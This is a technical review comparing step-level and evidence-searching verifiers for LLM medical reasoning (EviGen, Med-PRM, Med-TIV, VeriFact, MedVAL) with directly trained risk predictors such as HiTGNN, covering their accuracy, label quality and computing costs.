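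The scaling reduced the expected calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, from 0.780 to 0.028. This result depends on how common errors were among those 200 patients. If ordinary explanations contain fewer errors than GPT-4o-mini inserted, a step with a score of 0.375 will be sound more than 37.5% of the time.

EviGen flags any step that scores below 0.5. To score a whole explanation, it multiplies the step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did in mathematics. If an explanation has 27 sound steps that each score 0.963, the product is about 0.36. Replacing one of them with a typical corrupted step lowers it to 0.14. The product can therefore rank explanations of similar length for the same patient, but a hospital could not treat it as the probability that an explanation is sound.

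On constructed errors, the verifier distinguished sound steps from corrupted ones with an AUC of 0.978. When it flagged a step, it identified the right error type in 88.2 percent of cases. The product ranked the sound version of an explanation above a corrupted one in 98.8 percent of pairs.

The last figure is the least impressive, because every corrupted version contains at least three errors and a very low score on one of them may be enough. Software could also catch two of the error types, altered attribution scores and altered note IDs, by comparing them with the input, without a trained model. The verifier's scores separated good explanations from bad ones much less clearly when Li and colleagues tested it on outputs that had not been deliberately corrupted.

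### Related verifiers for visit notes and exam questions

EviGen's training method comes from the verifier that Wang and colleagues built for notes drafted from conversations between doctors and patients. They treated each sentence as a step and added completeness checks after each medical problem and at the end of the note, so that the verifier wouldn't favor short, incomplete notes. Clinicians who had reviewed LLM-written notes identified three common types of error, which Gemini Pro 1.5 then inserted, and the team created a fourth type by deleting steps. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the resulting 9,680 samples picked the original note over its corrupted versions for 79 of 80 test conversations. When it had to pick which of three notes without inserted errors physicians preferred, it was right for 45 of the 80. Gemini Pro 1.5 was right for 40, and guessing would give about 27. Being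 able to find inserted errors evidently isn't enough to judge quality as physicians do. Still, a verifier trained on step labels did better than one trained with only one label per note, even when both gave a single score for the whole note.

A verifier that compares steps with a patient's notes may still miss the mistake about Class 2 obesity, because the cutoff of 35 is general medical knowledge and need not appear in the notes. Yun, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Med-PRM*, supply such knowledge by searching clinical guidelines, textbooks and other medical references and giving the verifier the best matches along with the question and the reasoning. They use the lowest step score as the score of the whole chain, which avoids penalizing long chains as multiplying the step scores would. They sampled 64 answers per question from Meerkat-8B, a medical model, on questions from the US medical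 licensing exam. A majority vote was right 76.0 percent of the time, and a vote weighted by the verifier's scores was right 80.4 percent. One training example concerns a woman with Graves' disease, an autoimmune thyroid disorder. The first two steps correctly connect her bulging eyes with her thyroid, but the fifth gives the wrong mechanism and leads to a wrong answer. An outcome label would mark the whole chain as wrong, whereas Med-PRM labels the first two steps correct and the last two incorrect, as the medical experts did.

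### Which errors get through

Zheng and colleagues built MedPRMBench to measure which medical errors step verifiers catch. Its 6,500 test questions come from seven medical question sets, and each has one sound chain of reasoning and one with constructed errors. The 13,000 chains have 113,910 step labels. The errors fall into 14 types, from a miscalculated dose to a skipped allergy check. Eighty-six physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals reviewed the material.

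To measure how far physicians agree on such labels, the team had two of them review each of 1,000 questions independently. They agreed on 84.7 percent of the steps. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, which Cohen's kappa takes into account:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, about 50 percent. Kappa was 0.69, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Both physicians started from the same machine-proposed labels, which probably made them agree more often. They still disagreed on 15 percent of the steps, so step labels in medicine are themselves uncertain.

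The benchmark's main score averages two F1 scores, one for finding erroneous steps and one for recognizing sound ones. (F1 combines precision and recall.) Of 20 models that worked from a prompt alone, GPT-5.4 scored highest, at 75.4 percent. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, scored 57.5 percent from a prompt and 86.6 percent after training on 6,870 other questions from the same project. The same procedure produced the errors in its training data and in the test, an advantage that GPT-5.4 lacked.

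Verifiers with similar scores can also behave very differently. The trained Qwen model flagged 75.7 percent of erroneous steps and wrongly flagged 4.8 percent of the sound steps in the same chains. The released version of Med-PRM flagged 83.8 percent of erroneous steps but also 60 percent of sound ones, and its overall score was 56.1 percent. A clinician would soon start to ignore a verifier with that many false alarms.

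The trained model's recall varied widely by type of error:

| Error | How the team constructed it | Erroneous steps | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | Altered a number | 904 | 97.5% |
| Invented patient information | Fabricated a finding | 3,888 | 86.4% |
| Missing safety check | Removed the check | 1,900 | 68.8% |
| False medical claim | Replaced a medical fact | 7,248 | 67.2% |
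| Missing prerequisite | Deleted a necessary step | 1,124 | 53.4% |

The model failed to detect nearly half of the omitted prerequisites and about a third of the omitted safety checks. Omissions are hard to find because every remaining sentence may be true. In a diabetes forecast, the reasoner might treat a high glucose reading as a warning sign without checking whether the patient was taking steroids, which raise blood sugar. To catch this, a verifier would have to check for steroid use even though the reasoning never mentions it.

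Training on more examples of these errors helps the model catch them. Zheng and colleagues compared training sets of equal size, with and without examples of each type. Including examples of missing safety checks raised the share of those errors that the model caught by 20.2 percentage points, and including examples of missing prerequisites raised the share caught for that type by 7.4 points. Both changes slightly increased false alarms on sound reasoning chains, by 1.6 and 1.3 points respectively.

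Another experiment casts doubt on whether the trained model was checking the reasoning against the patient's case at all. Zheng and colleagues replaced each question with an unrelated one and left the reasoning unchanged. The model gave the same verdict on 96.7 percent of the steps. Some steps state medical facts that hold for any patient, but many others described findings that weren't in the new question. A verifier that compared those steps with the question should have rejected them. The model seems to judge a step mostly by how it reads and how it fits with the steps around it.

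Constructed errors may encourage this, because they can be partly identified by their wording. The team trained a simple program to detect errors by weighing the words in a single step, without the question or the other steps. It reached an AUC of 75.2 percent on a set of sound and erroneous steps matched for length and position. EviGen's verifier also learned from errors that an LLM inserted, so it could have the same weakness despite the paraphrasing. An easy test would be to give it another patient's evidence and count how many of its verdicts change.

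Step scores alone were also a poor way to choose an answer. Zheng and colleagues sampled 64 chains per question from three models on two sets of exam questions. The highest-scoring chain's answer was less accurate than a majority vote in five of the six model and question-set combinations. Weighting the votes by the scores beat the plain majority in all six, by 0.2 to 1.1 points. This is another reason for a system like REVEAL to let several paths vote, even if its verifier was trained on step labels.

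### Who supplies the step labels

The main practical objection to step verifiers is that their labels are expensive. Wang and colleagues call the cost of human labeling at scale "prohibitive".

Constructed errors avoid most of that cost. EviGen's training set required 162,000 corrupted explanations, which an inexpensive model like GPT-4o-mini can feasibly produce. But the explanations quote patients' notes, and Li and colleagues accessed GPT-4o-mini through a cloud service. A hospital with REVEAL's privacy constraints would have to insert the errors with an open model running on its own computers. Wang and colleagues expect a strong open model to do this equally well.

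An LLM can also judge the steps. Yun and colleagues gave Gemini 2.0 Flash medical references and used it to label their whole training set for about $20. On 180 steps from six questions, its labels correlated with those of a physician and two senior medical students at 0.74 for easy questions and 0.71 for hard ones. The team also tried a common automatic method, which has a model continue the reasoning from each step and labels the step by whether the continuations reach the right answer. On the hard questions, these labels correlated with the experts' at only 0.31 to 0.34, because sound early steps often led to wrong answers.

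Gemini's prompt included the correct answer and told it to give a score of 0 to any explanation that didn't match. This helps with exam questions, where the answer key is usually right, but it could mislead in risk prediction, where the "correct answer" would be what later happened to the patient. A careful argument for low risk could get bad step labels because the patient was unlucky. The step labels would then have the same fault as the outcome labels they were meant to replace.

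Fixed rules can replace the judge where medicine has clear criteria. *Beyond Outcome Verification* applies this idea to assessing the risk of bias in medical studies, where guidelines specify the steps to each decision and a program can check every one. Its F1 scores were up to 20 percent higher than those of leading models, and 6.5 percent higher than those from training that rewarded only the final answer. Such rules could check some steps in a diabetes forecast, including the one that put a BMI of 33.4 in the wrong class. It would be hard to write a rule for how much weight to give a mother's diabetes when the patient's own glucose is normal, because that is a matter of judgment.

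Physicians can also correct labels that a machine has proposed, which takes less work than labeling from scratch. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of these corrections by training Qwen3-8B three times with them and three times without them, on the same questions. The corrections raised the share of erroneous steps that the model caught from 70.1 to 76.7 percent, and reduced the share of sound reasoning chains with at least one false alarm from 5.6 to 2.1 percent.

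Correcting the labels took a lot of physicians' time. They reviewed 14,982 candidate questions, and a second physician checked the first one's work in nearly every case. Some of the improvement may also reflect the reviewers' habits, because the test labels went through the same process and a model trained on corrected labels could learn the reviewers' conventions along with the medicine. The team accepted a physician's correction only if at least two of three LLMs supported it, and dropped the 1,600 questions where the correction didn't get that support. Physicians' labels might have added the most on those questions.

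## The case for a verifier that looks up evidence and explains its verdict

A verifier that judges from memory can approve a false statement because it sounds like the medical text in its training data. If the verifier gives only a score, a clinician can't inspect the reasoning behind it. The alternative is a verifier that looks up evidence as it reads and explains its verdict.

A verifier can look up evidence in textbooks and research papers or in the patient's own record. It needs the literature to check general claims, such as the BMI at which Class 2 obesity begins, and the record to check claims about the patient, such as whether the woman with the BMI of 33.4 has a diabetic mother. The analysis of her risk contains both kinds of claim, so a verifier that searches only one source can check only some of them.

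### How Med-TIV searches medical literature

*Scaling Medical Reasoning Verification via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Med-TIV, a verifier that searches medical literature while it judges answers to exam questions. Med-PRM, the step verifier from Yun and colleagues, also uses medical references, but it searches only once, before it starts judging. If the fifth step mentions a drug that the search missed, Med-PRM can't look it up.

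In Med-TIV, the verifier receives the question and the reasoner's explanation and begins an analysis. If it needs a fact, it writes a search query. A search program compares the query with about 24 million passages from medical textbooks and PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and adds the three closest matches to the verifier's input. The verifier then continues its analysis, searching again if needed. When it has enough information, it outputs 1 if the explanation is free of errors and 0 if it contains any.

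In symbols, let $x$ be the question, $y$ the explanation, and $t_{k-1}$ everything the verifier has written and read before round $k$. The verifier $V$ produces some reasoning $r_k$ and a query $a_k$, and the search program $E$ returns documents $o_k$:

$$(r_k, a_k) \sim V(x, y, t_{k-1}), \qquad o_k = E(a_k).$$

The next round begins with all three added to the end of $t_{k-1}$.

One published example concerns a 67-year-old man with bladder cancer who has ringing in his ears and hearing loss a week after his first chemotherapy. The question is how the drug that caused these symptoms attacks the cancer. The reasoner attributed the symptoms to taxanes, which act on the cell's internal scaffolding. The verifier identified cisplatin as a common treatment for this cancer, searched for its side effects, and found that it damages hearing. The verifier rejected the reasoner's explanation because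 cisplatin works by cross-linking DNA.

In this example, the verifier recalled the decisive fact, cisplatin, before it searched, and the search confirmed it. A verifier that had not learned the link between cisplatin and bladder cancer might not have searched for the right evidence. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their literature collection may not cover recent findings, rare diseases or regional guidelines.

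### Learning to write critiques from yes-or-no labels

Med-TIV's verifier writes critiques even though its training labels, like REVEAL's, give only one yes or no for each whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues made this possible by using reinforcement learning, in which a model makes several attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that earned a reward. The starting model, Llama 3.1 8B, could already write a medical analysis when asked, so training needed no example analyses.

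For each training explanation, the verifier makes a group of attempts, eight in the final round of training. Each attempt earns a reward

$$R = R_c \times R_f.$$

$R_c$ is 1 if the final verdict matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. $R_f$ is 1 if the attempt follows the required format, 0.25 if it is correct but repeats the formatting tags too often, and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If six of eight well-formatted attempts are correct, the average is 0.75, so each correct attempt gets +0.25 and each wrong one gets −0.75. Training makes the words and queries in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely.

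If all eight attempts earn the same reward, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore keep an explanation only if at least two attempts, $g$ and $g'$, earn different rewards:

$$R^{(g)} \neq R^{(g')} \quad \text{for some } g, g'.$$

They draw new explanations until 20,000 pass this filter, half labeled correct and half incorrect, and repeat the selection for a second round of training. After the first round, the verifier judges some of the earlier cases reliably, so the filter removes them and harder cases replace them.

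REVEAL has a similar filter, but it looks for disagreement among the reasoner's predictions, whereas Med-TIV's looks for disagreement among the verifier's verdicts. Med-TIV is meant to stop plausible falsehoods, but if its verifier approves a false explanation on all eight attempts, the filter discards the case and the mistake goes uncorrected. Search can help only if at least one attempt happens to look up the right evidence.

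The reward also doesn't depend on the quality of the critique, so an attempt that rejects a bad explanation for a mistaken reason gets the same reward as one that finds the real error. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier gets no guidance on when to search or how to use what it finds. Their benchmarks measure whether the system chooses the right exam answer, not how often the written reasons are true.

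It is also unclear what Med-TIV's labels mean. Zhang and colleagues call them "human-annotated", but the labels come from the Med-PRM dataset, for which Yun and colleagues describe no human labeling of whole explanations, only the experts' check of 180 steps. Yun and colleagues also note that the usual way of labeling a whole explanation "only considers the final answer". Med-TIV's labels were most likely made that way, by comparing each answer with the exam key. If so, Med-TIV is instructed to look for any error in the reasoning, but its reward depends on whether the answer was right.

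### What Med-TIV adds on medical exams

Like REVEAL, Med-TIV turns the probabilities of its two permitted answers into a verifier score, but it does this after writing its critique. Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer from $N$ reasoning paths. Let $a_j$ be the answer of path $j$, $s_j$ its score and $v_j$ its verdict, 1 or 0. Best-of-N takes the answer of the single highest-scoring path:

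$$\hat a = a_{j^*}, \qquad j^* = \arg\max_j s_j.$$

Hard weighting discards the rejected paths and takes a majority vote among the rest:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j\,\mathbb{1}[a_j = a].$$

Soft weighting is the score-weighted vote that Fadeeva and colleagues propose:

$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{j=1}^{N} s_j\,\mathbb{1}[a_j = a].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[a_j = a]$ is 1 when path $j$ gives answer $a$ and 0 when it doesn't.

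The three rules can each select a different answer. Suppose one path leads to A with a score of 0.95, two lead to B with 0.60 and 0.55, and four lead to C with 0.40 each, and the verifier approves any path above 0.5. Best-of-N selects A. Hard weighting selects B, by two votes to one. Soft weighting selects C, whose scores add up to 1.60, against 1.15 for B and 0.95 for A.

On MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, hard weighting did best or tied for best with all three reasoners. Each reasoner produced up to 32 paths per question:

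| Reasoner | One path | Self-consistency | Best-of-N | Soft weighting | Hard weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60.96% | 66.38% | 72.35% | 75.02% | 75.26% |
| AlphaMed-7B | 71.01% | 74.23% | 75.02% | 75.33% | 75.65% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.21% | 75.26% | 75.57% | 75.96% | 75.96% |

The gains shrink quickly as the reasoner improves. Compared with self-consistency, hard weighting adds 8.9 points for the weakest reasoner, 1.4 for AlphaMed (a model trained for medicine) and 0.7 for the largest. All three end up within a point of each other, which suggests that the verifier limits their scores. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger open model in the same comparison, scored 90.34 percent without a verifier.

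Part of the large gain for Qwen2.5-7B may come from pairing it with a model that has more medical knowledge. Llama 3.1 8B, the verifier's base model, scores 70.93 percent on MedQA by itself, ten points above Qwen2.5-7B. But when Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier instead, accuracy still reached 72.35 percent, about six points above self-consistency. The training evidently adds something beyond the base model's existing knowledge.

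Searching contributes much less than training. In a separate experiment, a verifier trained without search raised Qwen2.5-7B from 60.96 to 69.60 percent, and adding search brought it to 70.54. For AlphaMed, the figures were 71.01, 76.12 and 77.14. The gain of about one point from search in each case is uncertain, because the final figures don't match the main results (they are lower for Qwen2.5-7B and higher for AlphaMed) and Zhang and colleagues don't explain the difference.

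With Qwen2.5-7B as the reasoner and the same medical literature to search, Med-TIV reached 72.1 percent from four paths per question, while Med-PRM needed 32 paths to reach 70.0 percent. If repeated searching adds only one percentage point, most of that lead probably comes from reinforcement learning or from writing an analysis before judging. The eightfold reduction in paths also covers only the reasoner's computation. Unlike Med-PRM, Med-TIV has to write a critique and often run searches for every path.

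On MedXpertQA, a harder exam aimed at practicing physicians, Med-TIV raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 12.15 to 16.04 percent. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a 32 percent improvement, which is a relative figure, and the system still gets about five of every six questions wrong.

### Searching the patient's own record

Textbooks can't confirm facts about an individual patient, such as whether the patient's mother had diabetes. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for such facts in the patient's record. The system checks any text about a patient, including text that a doctor wrote, and uses open models with no extra training. *NEJM AI* published the final study in December 2025.

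An LLM, Llama 3.1 70B, first splits the text into single claims, such as "The patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease." It splits the notes in the record the same way and stores the results as facts. For each claim, a search program finds related facts by meaning and by shared words, and a second program ranks them by relevance. The LLM then checks the claim against up to 50 facts, each labeled with its date, note type and author type. It gives one of three verdicts with a short written reason. "Supported" means the record fully backs the claim, "Not Supported" means the record contradicts it or backs only part of it, and "Not Addressed" means the record doesn't mention it.

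In one example, an LLM wrote in its summary of a hospital stay that doctors had intubated a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection because his septic shock was worsening. VeriFact found nursing notes showing that he was intubated for a procedure and had the tube removed shortly afterwards, so it marked the claim "Not Supported". Every event in the claim had happened and only the stated cause was wrong, so a reader who checked only whether the man had been intubated would have missed the error.

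Searching claim by claim also lets the verifier use a long record. REVEAL's predictions got worse when the models read more than two notes, but VeriFact improved as it retrieved more facts and was still improving at 50, the most the hardware allowed. VeriFact also did better with the patient's whole history than with the current hospital stay alone.

Chung and colleagues tested VeriFact on 100 patients from MIMIC-III, an older release of the Boston hospital's intensive care records. Each patient had two summaries of their hospital stay, the doctor's original and a new one by Llama 3.1 70B. The researchers split these summaries into 13,290 statements in total, some single claims and some whole sentences. Three of 25 clinicians judged each statement, which took 1,618 hours altogether, or about two and a half minutes per judgment. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) later released *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*,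 the data behind the journal article, with 13,070 statements and verdicts from nine open models.

The 2025 paper compares VeriFact's best results with the majority verdict of the three clinicians, and concludes that it may exceed the average clinician at this kind of fact-checking. The comparison isn't quite fair, because it sets VeriFact's agreement with the majority against the agreement between individual clinicians. When three clinicians split two to one, two of the three possible pairs disagree, but only one clinician in three disagrees with the majority. A clinician's disagreement with the majority is therefore about half the disagreement between pairs. The last column below uses this to estimate how often a typical clinician would match the majority:

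| LLM-written summaries | Agreement between clinicians | VeriFact and the majority | One clinician and the majority (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single claims | 88.5% | 88.8% | about 94% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% | about 92% |

By this estimate, VeriFact does as well as a typical clinician on sentences but worse on single claims. The estimate somewhat overstates how well the clinicians do, since each clinician's own vote counts toward the majority. Most claims in the LLM-written summaries are supported, so even a system that approved everything would agree with the clinicians much of the time.

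The clinicians often disagreed about which claims were unsupported. Among single claims from LLM-written summaries that at least one clinician judged "Not Supported", agreement was only 34 percent. Selecting claims this way guarantees some disagreement, but agreement would be much higher if all three clinicians regularly spotted the same errors. VeriFact's reference standard is therefore weakest for unsupported claims, which are the ones a verifier is meant to find.

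VeriFact did worse on summaries written by doctors. It agreed with the clinicians on about 79 percent of statements when the two negative verdicts were combined. The doctors knew things from other wards' notes and bedside conversations that MIMIC-III doesn't contain. A reasoner's explanation should be more like the LLM-written summaries, because the reasoner has only the notes.

VeriFact also treats everything in the record as true, so it will support a misdiagnosis that one doctor copied from another's note. It doesn't look for omissions, and it can create errors when it splits a sentence into separate claims. For example, one LLM-written sentence listed several tests and several conditions they had ruled out, and VeriFact turned part of it into the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eye.

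### Grading errors by the harm they could do

VeriFact's verdicts don't distinguish trivial mistakes from dangerous ones. The wrong obesity class in the REVEAL example might not affect the woman's care, but an invented blood sugar result could lead to treatment she doesn't need. *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with MedVAL, a method for training a model to list the errors in a medical text and grade their risk. Expert review is unnecessary at Level 1, optional at Level 2 and required at Level 3. At Level 4, an expert must rewrite the text.

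MedVAL compares a text with the source it came from, such as an LLM's summary with the radiology findings it summarizes. It doesn't search for evidence. In one example, the findings included no sign of pneumonia, but the summary contained the phrase "Suggestive of pneumonia". GPT-4o rated this summary low risk before MedVAL training. After training, it identified the false phrase and a misplaced calcification, the same two errors a physician had found.

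The training data contain constructed errors, and no physician labeled them. GPT-4o writes a clean version of each text and a corrupted one, with instructions to make the errors harmless, moderately risky or dangerous. A second GPT-4o prompt then grades both versions. Let $\delta$ be the requested severity (0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1), $a$ the grade of the clean version and $b$ the grade of the corrupted one. Aali and colleagues measure how well the grades fit the request:

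$$M = 1 - \frac{a^2 + (b - \delta)^2 + (b - a - \delta)^2}{6}.$$

They keep an example if $M$ is at least 0.9. If the clean version gets a 0 and GPT-4o grades the corrupted version 0.33 when the requested severity was 0.67, $M$ is 0.96 and they keep the example. If GPT-4o overlooks the errors and grades the corrupted version 0 as well, $M$ is 0.85 and they discard it. Of 2,000 examples, 1,131 passed. In the other 869, GPT-4o had either failed to insert errors of the requested severity or failed to recognize the errors it had inserted. Models trained on the filtered set did better than models trained on all 2,000.

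Twelve physicians graded 840 LLM-written texts for the test, including answers to medication questions, radiology summaries, Spanish translations and visit notes. The LLM again had instructions to include errors of varying severity, but it often departed from those instructions and made other errors. Aali and colleagues scored the models by F1 against the physicians' grades. Training raised the average F1 of five models from 66.2 to 82.8 percent for classifying texts as safe (Levels 1 and 2) or unsafe (Levels 3 and 4).

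Llama 3.2 3B accounts for most of that rise. It went from 15.3 to 80.9 percent, while the other four models improved from 78.9 to 83.3 percent on average. For Qwen3-4B, the best of the small models, training mainly reduced false alarms. The share of safe texts that it correctly passed rose from 64.3 to 75.2 percent, while the share of unsafe texts that it flagged went from 85.8 to 83.9 percent, so it still missed about one unsafe text in six. Choosing among all four levels was much harder, and the best model, GPT-4o after training, reached an F1 of 58.7 percent.

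More than one physician graded 90 of the texts, 15 from each task, and the physicians agreed well with each other. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.85 for the four levels and 0.75 for safe versus unsafe. On the same 90 texts, Aali and colleagues found that the trained GPT-4o was no worse than a single physician, allowing a margin of five F1 points.

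### Looking up evidence about a forecast

A forecast can't be checked until the outcome is known, whereas an exam answer can be checked against a key and a summary against the notes behind it. Med-TIV caught the chemotherapy error by working out the right answer, but no search can show whether the woman with the BMI of 33.4 will develop diabetes. A literature search could find studies of how much a diabetic parent raises the risk, and a record search could find an earlier blood sugar test that the reasoner did not use. Either would improve the explanation, but the prediction could still be wrong.

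Researchers already check explanations of forecasts this way by hand. For *Explainable AI for mental health emergency returns*, evaluators checked every fact in an LLM's explanation of a patient's risk against the record. If the explanation gave a heart rate of 120, they looked for that value among the vital signs. They also looked for invented social circumstances, such as homelessness guessed from a patient's demographics. VeriFact could automate much of this work, but it would check only the facts behind the forecast, not how much weight each fact deserves.

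Med-TIV's training method has a further problem with forecasts. Suppose a hospital rewarded the verifier whenever its verdict matched the patient's outcome. For patients whose real risk of diabetes is 70 percent, a verifier that always approves a prediction of diabetes would receive an average reward of 0.70. One that approves it 70 percent of the time would receive only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.58. Training would therefore push the verifier score toward 1 when it should be 0.7. Exam questions don't have this problem because each has one right answer.

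REVEAL's training doesn't have this flaw, because its penalty is lowest on average when the score equals the true probability. A searching verifier could avoid the flaw too if it were trained with a different reward, such as $1 - (s - c)^2$, where $s$ is the verifier score and $c$ is 1 if the prediction came true and 0 if it didn't.

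## The case for predicting risk without a verifier

A hospital can make an outcome label only once it knows what happened to the patient. It could use that knowledge to train a model that predicts the disease directly from the notes, without a reasoner, sampled explanations or a vote. All the training would then go into the forecast, which may make it more accurate, and the system would need far less computing power to run.

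REVEAL's verifier may already work much like a model that predicts risk directly, since it can judge a prediction without using the explanation. If so, the hospital is paying to generate ten explanations for a forecast the small verifier could have made by itself.

### The same small model with and without a reasoner

Chaturvedi and colleagues tested this alternative. They took Llama 3.2 1B, the model they had turned into REVEAL's verifier, and fine-tuned a second copy to answer only "true" or "false" when asked whether a patient would develop type 2 diabetes. This direct classifier reads the same demographics and the same last two notes. They also built HiTGNN, a network that works on medical events and their order in time instead of on raw text. The table gives AUC and F1 in percent:

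| | Private hospital: AUC | Private hospital: F1 | MIMIC-IV: AUC | MIMIC-IV: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | 57.98 | 65.24 | 53.13 | 51.60 |
| Direct classifier | 65.06 | 61.62 | 64.41 | 59.17 |
| HiTGNN | 72.24 | 67.28 | 67.49 | 61.87 |

The test sets are small (712 and 291 patients), so some of these gaps could be due to chance. To check, the team ran a bootstrap test, redrawing the test patients at random 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the difference between each pair of systems each time. The classifier's lead over REVEAL in AUC was statistically significant in both collections, and so was its lead in F1 on MIMIC-IV. REVEAL's higher F1 on the private collection was not significant.

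The two systems also make different mistakes. On the private collection, the classifier correctly labels 78.9 percent of the patients who develop diabetes but only 46.4 percent of those who don't. REVEAL correctly labels 61.0 percent of those who develop it and 69.7 percent of those who don't. A hospital could reduce the classifier's false alarms by raising the probability at which it answers "true", but the classifier would then miss more cases.

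REVEAL's reported AUC on the private collection, 57.98 percent, is lower than its final labels alone would give. A system that gives only two labels has an AUC equal to the average of its recalls on the two classes, which for REVEAL would be 65.3 percent. The reported figure must therefore come from a finer score that ranks patients worse than the final labels do. Chaturvedi and colleagues don't explain how they turned ten scored paths into one number per patient, so some of the classifier's lead on this collection may come from that choice. On MIMIC-IV the same calculation gives 53.1 percent, almost exactly the reported figure, so this problem doesn't affect the classifier's 11-point lead there.

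The classifier also had more patients to learn from. REVEAL's filter left the verifier with 1,110 of the 2,620 patients outside the test set in the private collection, and 1,836 of the 5,511 in MIMIC-IV.

On MIMIC-IV, the fine-tuned model, which has 1.24 billion weights, had a higher AUC than larger models that were prompted but not trained on outcomes. GPT-4o reached 57.75 percent, and DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights, reached 55.02 percent.

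In intensive care, a newer model also did worse than a small trained network. Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, asked GPT-5.1 to use patients' vital signs and laboratory results to predict deaths in one dataset and sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in another. Its AUC was 83.9 percent for deaths and 72.2 percent for sepsis. GRU-D, a small network design from 2018, reached 87.1 and 89.7 percent after training on outcomes.

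### How HiTGNN uses the order of events

HiTGNN first turns each note into a graph, a set of points joined by lines. One model finds the problems, tests, treatments and dates in the note and works out which came before which. Other software merges different names for the same thing and adds general knowledge from UMLS, a large medical vocabulary, such as the fact that a stent is a medical device. A private-hospital note becomes a graph of about 115 points. Each point $v$ has a list of numbers $h_v$ that describes it, and the network updates that list using the points joined to it, $N(v)$:

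$$h_v^{\text{new}} = h_v + \text{LayerNorm}\Big(W_1 h_v + W_2\,\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u \in N(v)} h_u\Big).$$

Training sets the matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$, and LayerNorm rescales the result. The network then averages all the points into one summary per note. A second network processes the summaries of the last five notes in sequence and outputs a probability of diabetes. Order can change what a finding means, since high glucose is a weaker sign of diabetes after steroid treatment than before it.

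HiTGNN's AUC was significantly higher than REVEAL's on both collections. Its AUC lead over the direct classifier was significant on the private collection but not on MIMIC-IV. The paper's main table lists HiTGNN's recall on the private collection as 58.4 percent for patients who develop diabetes and 76.7 percent for the rest, but the bootstrap results make sense only if those two numbers are swapped. If so, HiTGNN identifies 76.7 percent of the patients who develop diabetes, compared with 61.0 percent for REVEAL.

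The evidence is weaker that the order of events within a note explains this success. Removing the time relations did not significantly change the AUC on the private collection, although it lowered recall for diabetics. The model that extracts those relations is also often wrong, with an F1 of 38 percent on nine notes that an expert and a physician annotated.

HiTGNN's result also depends on how the notes are processed. One optional step deletes time relations that contradict each other. Without it, the AUC on the private collection fell from 72.2 to 65.0 percent, which is no better than the direct classifier. On MIMIC-IV, however, including the step lowered the AUC from 67.1 to 64.0 percent, so another hospital couldn't know in advance whether to use it.

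REVEAL had one good result, when Chaturvedi and colleagues grouped the diabetic patients by the time between their last note and their diagnosis. HiTGNN was the most accurate for diagnoses within a year and a half, but REVEAL had the highest AUC on MIMIC-IV for diagnoses roughly one to four years away.

### What each system costs to run

Chaturvedi and colleagues ran all three systems on a single A100, a processor designed for AI work:

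| | Training time | Time per patient | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| REVEAL | 30 hours | 62 seconds | 17.4 GB |
| Direct classifier | 18 hours | 0.2 seconds | 2.4 GB |
| HiTGNN | 1.5 minutes | 0.01 seconds | 0.04 GB |

REVEAL's reported training time doesn't include sampling five explanations for every training patient, which takes about 30 seconds per patient. For the private collection's 2,620 patients, that adds roughly 22 hours.

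HiTGNN's figures leave out much more, because they exclude the time spent turning each note into a graph, which was about 42 seconds for the private hospital and 16 seconds for MIMIC-IV. At the private hospital's speeds, screening 10,000 patients with three notes each would take REVEAL about seven days and the direct classifier 33 minutes. HiTGNN would make its predictions in under two minutes, but preparing the notes would first take more than 14 days.

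The hospital would have to prepare each note only once. The slowest software processed notes one at a time, so running several copies should shorten the wait considerably. Still, of the three, only the direct classifier is fast from start to finish.

REVEAL spends nearly all of its 62 seconds writing ten explanations, about six seconds each. A hospital could instead run the classifier on every patient and ask a language model for a single explanation when a doctor wants one.

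### A trained predictor with a language model to explain it

EviGen's step verifier checks explanations but doesn't affect the forecast. Its predictor cuts the record into 200-token passages and converts each passage and diagnosis code into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It also learns a small set of search queries, which are lists of numbers of the same kind. For each query that suits the patient, the predictor retrieves the four closest items, and it estimates the risk from everything it has retrieved. Training on outcomes adjusts the queries, without human instructions on what to look for, until they find passages that help predict the disease.

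Li and colleagues compared this predictor with four language models that received either the full record or passages found by expert-reviewed searches. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the same outcomes, using the latest 32,000 tokens of each record. The table gives AUC in percent:

| Forecast | Best prompted language model | Fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B | EviGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 83.1 | 88.1 | 87.1 |
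| Autism | 69.1 | 66.3 | 73.0 |
| ADHD | 61.5 | 56.0 | 70.4 |

A model trained on outcomes gave the best result in every row. The fine-tuned language model did slightly better than EviGen at predicting death, where most records fit within its length limit, but much worse on the childhood forecasts, where the records are long and the useful facts are scattered. It also took 35 to 80 processor-hours to train, while EviGen's predictor took less than half an hour on a smaller processor.

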